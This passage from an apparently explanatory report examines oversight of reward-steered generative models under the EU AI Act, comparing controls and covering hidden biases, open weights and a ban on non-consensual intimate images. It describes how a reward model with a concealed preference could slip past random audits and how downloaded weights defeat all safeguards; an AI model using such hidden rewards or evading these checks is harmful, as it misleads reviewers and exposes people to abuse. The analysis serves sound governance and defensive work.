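The gap also includes most fine-tuning by a reward, which would fall far below the one-third threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present. Fine-tuning and steering can in theory produce the same reward-tilted distribution, and the law would usually cover neither. Closing the gap would achieve little by itself, because a modifier has to document only the modification. For steering, the copyright policy and the summary of training data would be empty, leaving only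 the technical documentation.

For high-risk systems, the test is whether a change is a "substantial modification", regardless of how much computation it uses. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new reward could do either, and whoever added it would then become the system's provider. Under the amended Act, the original provider would have to tell them about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Companies that supply components, which could include reward models, must agree in writing on what information they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, and many popular reward models are openly available, so their users may not get this information.

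### A ban that depends on what comes out

Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling such a system applies if its purpose is to generate this material. It also applies if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification.

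This test does not depend on training or on how the developer describes the reward. In the experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women. Those images showed invented people, so they would not break the rule on identifiable people. An app that steers with PickScore to improve users' photographs might break the rule if it had the same effect on photographs of real women, and its developer could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

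The Act also lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as race, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data is not enough. It expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

### What each control catches

The table compares four controls. "Reward review" means documentation, an audit and sign-off before use. "Output checks" means filters, human review and counts over many outputs. The entries are judgements, not measured rates.

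| Failure | Reward review | Strength limit | Output checks | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Yes | Reduces the harm | Yes, if the fault is visible | No, if it is an accident |
| Omitted concern | If the reviewer thinks of it | Reduces the harm | If a check covers it | No |
| Known bias | Yes | Reduces the harm | Yes, by counting | Only by excluding the reward |
| Unknown bias | Sometimes | Reduces the harm | If someone counts the right thing | No |
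| Over-optimisation | Rarely | Yes | Yes, with a held-out measure | No |
| Sampler error | No | Partly | Yes, by comparing samplers | No |
| Bias carried by the base model | No | Can limit its growth | Yes, by counting | No |
| Deliberately harmful reward | If the reviewer can refuse it | Slows it down | For harms the filter recognises | Yes on a hosted service |

A reversed sign in a reward is easy to find by testing the reward on pairs of outputs. If a reward normally picks the better output 75 per cent of the time, its reversed version does so 25 per cent of the time and has only about one chance in 250 of getting more than half of 20 test pairs right. But the reward can still pass this test if the error is in the code that connects it to the sampler. The reviewer should therefore also steer generation on a few prompts and check that the average reward goes up.

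Reviewers can spot what is missing from some rewards more easily than from others. Anyone reading the brightness formula can see that it ignores the prompt, but the question about the clock showing 4:45 looked good until a search exploited it.

Output checks catch something in every row, but they work only after the outputs exist, and for molecules a real check may take months in a laboratory. Reward review is the only one of the four controls that can find a fault before anyone steers. Using both helps most when different people do each. Two controls that each miss 30 per cent of faults would together miss 9 per cent if their misses were independent, but both will probably miss a concern that the written objective leaves out.

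### Downloadable weights

People who run a model on their own computers can keep the reward private and remove the limits on steering strength, the logs and the filters. In that case, none of the safeguards in the table's row for deliberately harmful rewards work.

The law is also weakest here. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the Annex XI documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission accepts proportionate licence terms that forbid uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence could therefore forbid steering towards such harms, but the licensor would have to discover a breach before enforcing the ban.

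The new ban on intimate images also covers open-source systems, but its rule against using a system applies only to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes such images at home could be held liable only under other laws, such as national criminal law. The ban's rule on selling systems includes the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". Connecting a published reward to a published model can take a few dozen lines of code, and it is unclear whether that counts as significant.

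Developers can still remove dangerous material from the training data before releasing a model, which makes harmful outputs rarer and probably lower in quality. This protects well against best-of-n but less well against gradient guidance, which can push samples away from the base model's usual outputs. Reward oversight can't prevent determined misuse of downloadable weights, so a decision to release them should not rely on it.

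### Rewards that nobody can read

Reviewers can read a reward written as a formula, but they can't interpret a reward model by reading its millions or billions of parameters. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find some of what a reward model responds to, such as formatting, but not everything. For most reward models, a report can describe the training data and intended purpose, but reviewers have to rely on testing for the rest.

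Testing is harder if the supplier is hiding something. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to any picture containing one brand of soft drink, which appears in one in 10,000 images from the base model. A random audit of 3,000 base images has a 74 per cent chance of including no pictures of the drink. With exact steering, the drink would appear in about 1.5 per cent of images at λ = 1 and 69 per cent at λ = 2.

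A reviewer could find this preference by scoring a million base images and looking at the top 100. About 100 of the million would contain the drink, and if ordinary scores have a standard deviation of about one point, most of those would be near the top of the list. The search takes a lot of computation but doesn't require understanding the network. It would fail if the bonus depended on something the base model almost never draws, even though gradient guidance might still produce it. For a reward from an untrusted supplier, best-of-n with a small n is therefore much safer than guidance, whatever the audit finds.

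### Whose values count

Reviewers can only compare a reward with a written objective, and people may disagree about the objective. Steering exaggerates the majority's taste even when the reward model is fitted to every user's choices, as in the earlier example of the two portrait styles. If 60 per cent of users prefer one of two equally common styles, exact steering at λ = 5 produces that style in 88 per cent of outputs.

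A service can avoid this by fitting a separate reward to each group and using the one that matches the user, which satisfies both groups. This works for questions of taste, but not when the outputs affect people who are not users. If some users prefer pictures in which every surgeon is a man, or in which women wear fewer clothes, a personal reward satisfies them but harms other people. Personal rewards also increase the number of reward functions that someone has to review.

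The base model's defaults also reflect somebody's choices, so switching the reward off is not neutral. Gilbert and colleagues describe reward design as a political decision, and their template includes questions about who has a stake in the system and how they can contest what it does. The answers don't settle disagreement over the reward, but they show who made the decision, so that others can challenge it.

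### Whether an explicit reward is easier to oversee

The main argument for reward oversight is that steering keeps the objective in one separate function, whereas fine-tuning spreads the reward's effect across the model's weights. A reviewer can run that function on any output, including outputs the base model has never produced, compare two versions of it, and turn it off to see what changes.

This advantage is limited. A reward model can be larger than the base model, so keeping it in a separate file doesn't make it easy to understand. An auditor with access to a language model before tuning (p₁) and after tuning (p₂) can also compute an implied reward, log(p₂(x)/p₁(x)), for any text x. The advantage is clearer for image models, where these probabilities are much harder to calculate.

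Knowing the reward also doesn't tell the reviewer what the steered model will generate. In the video study by Cai and colleagues, scores on matched images poorly predicted the size of the gender shift. In the experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, PickScore's scores on matched images predicted the wrong direction for the racial shift. Reviewing the reward can therefore provide useful warnings, but it can't replace looking at steered samples.

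Steering can also make oversight harder than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning takes time and computation, and it produces a new model that a company may test before release. But someone can change a steering reward in an afternoon without leaving any record, and outsiders who monitor training computation would not detect the change.

The argument still holds for an organisation that wants oversight, because it can test a retrained model only through its outputs but can test a steered one through both the reward and the outputs. It has to repeat the tests after every change to the reward, base model, sampler or strength, so it makes sense to automate them. Testing best-of-8 on 500 prompts requires 4,000 images, which take just over an hour at one second each, and the first candidate for each prompt can serve as the unsteered comparison. The system can then block the new setting until a person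 has looked at any oversight metric that moved too far.
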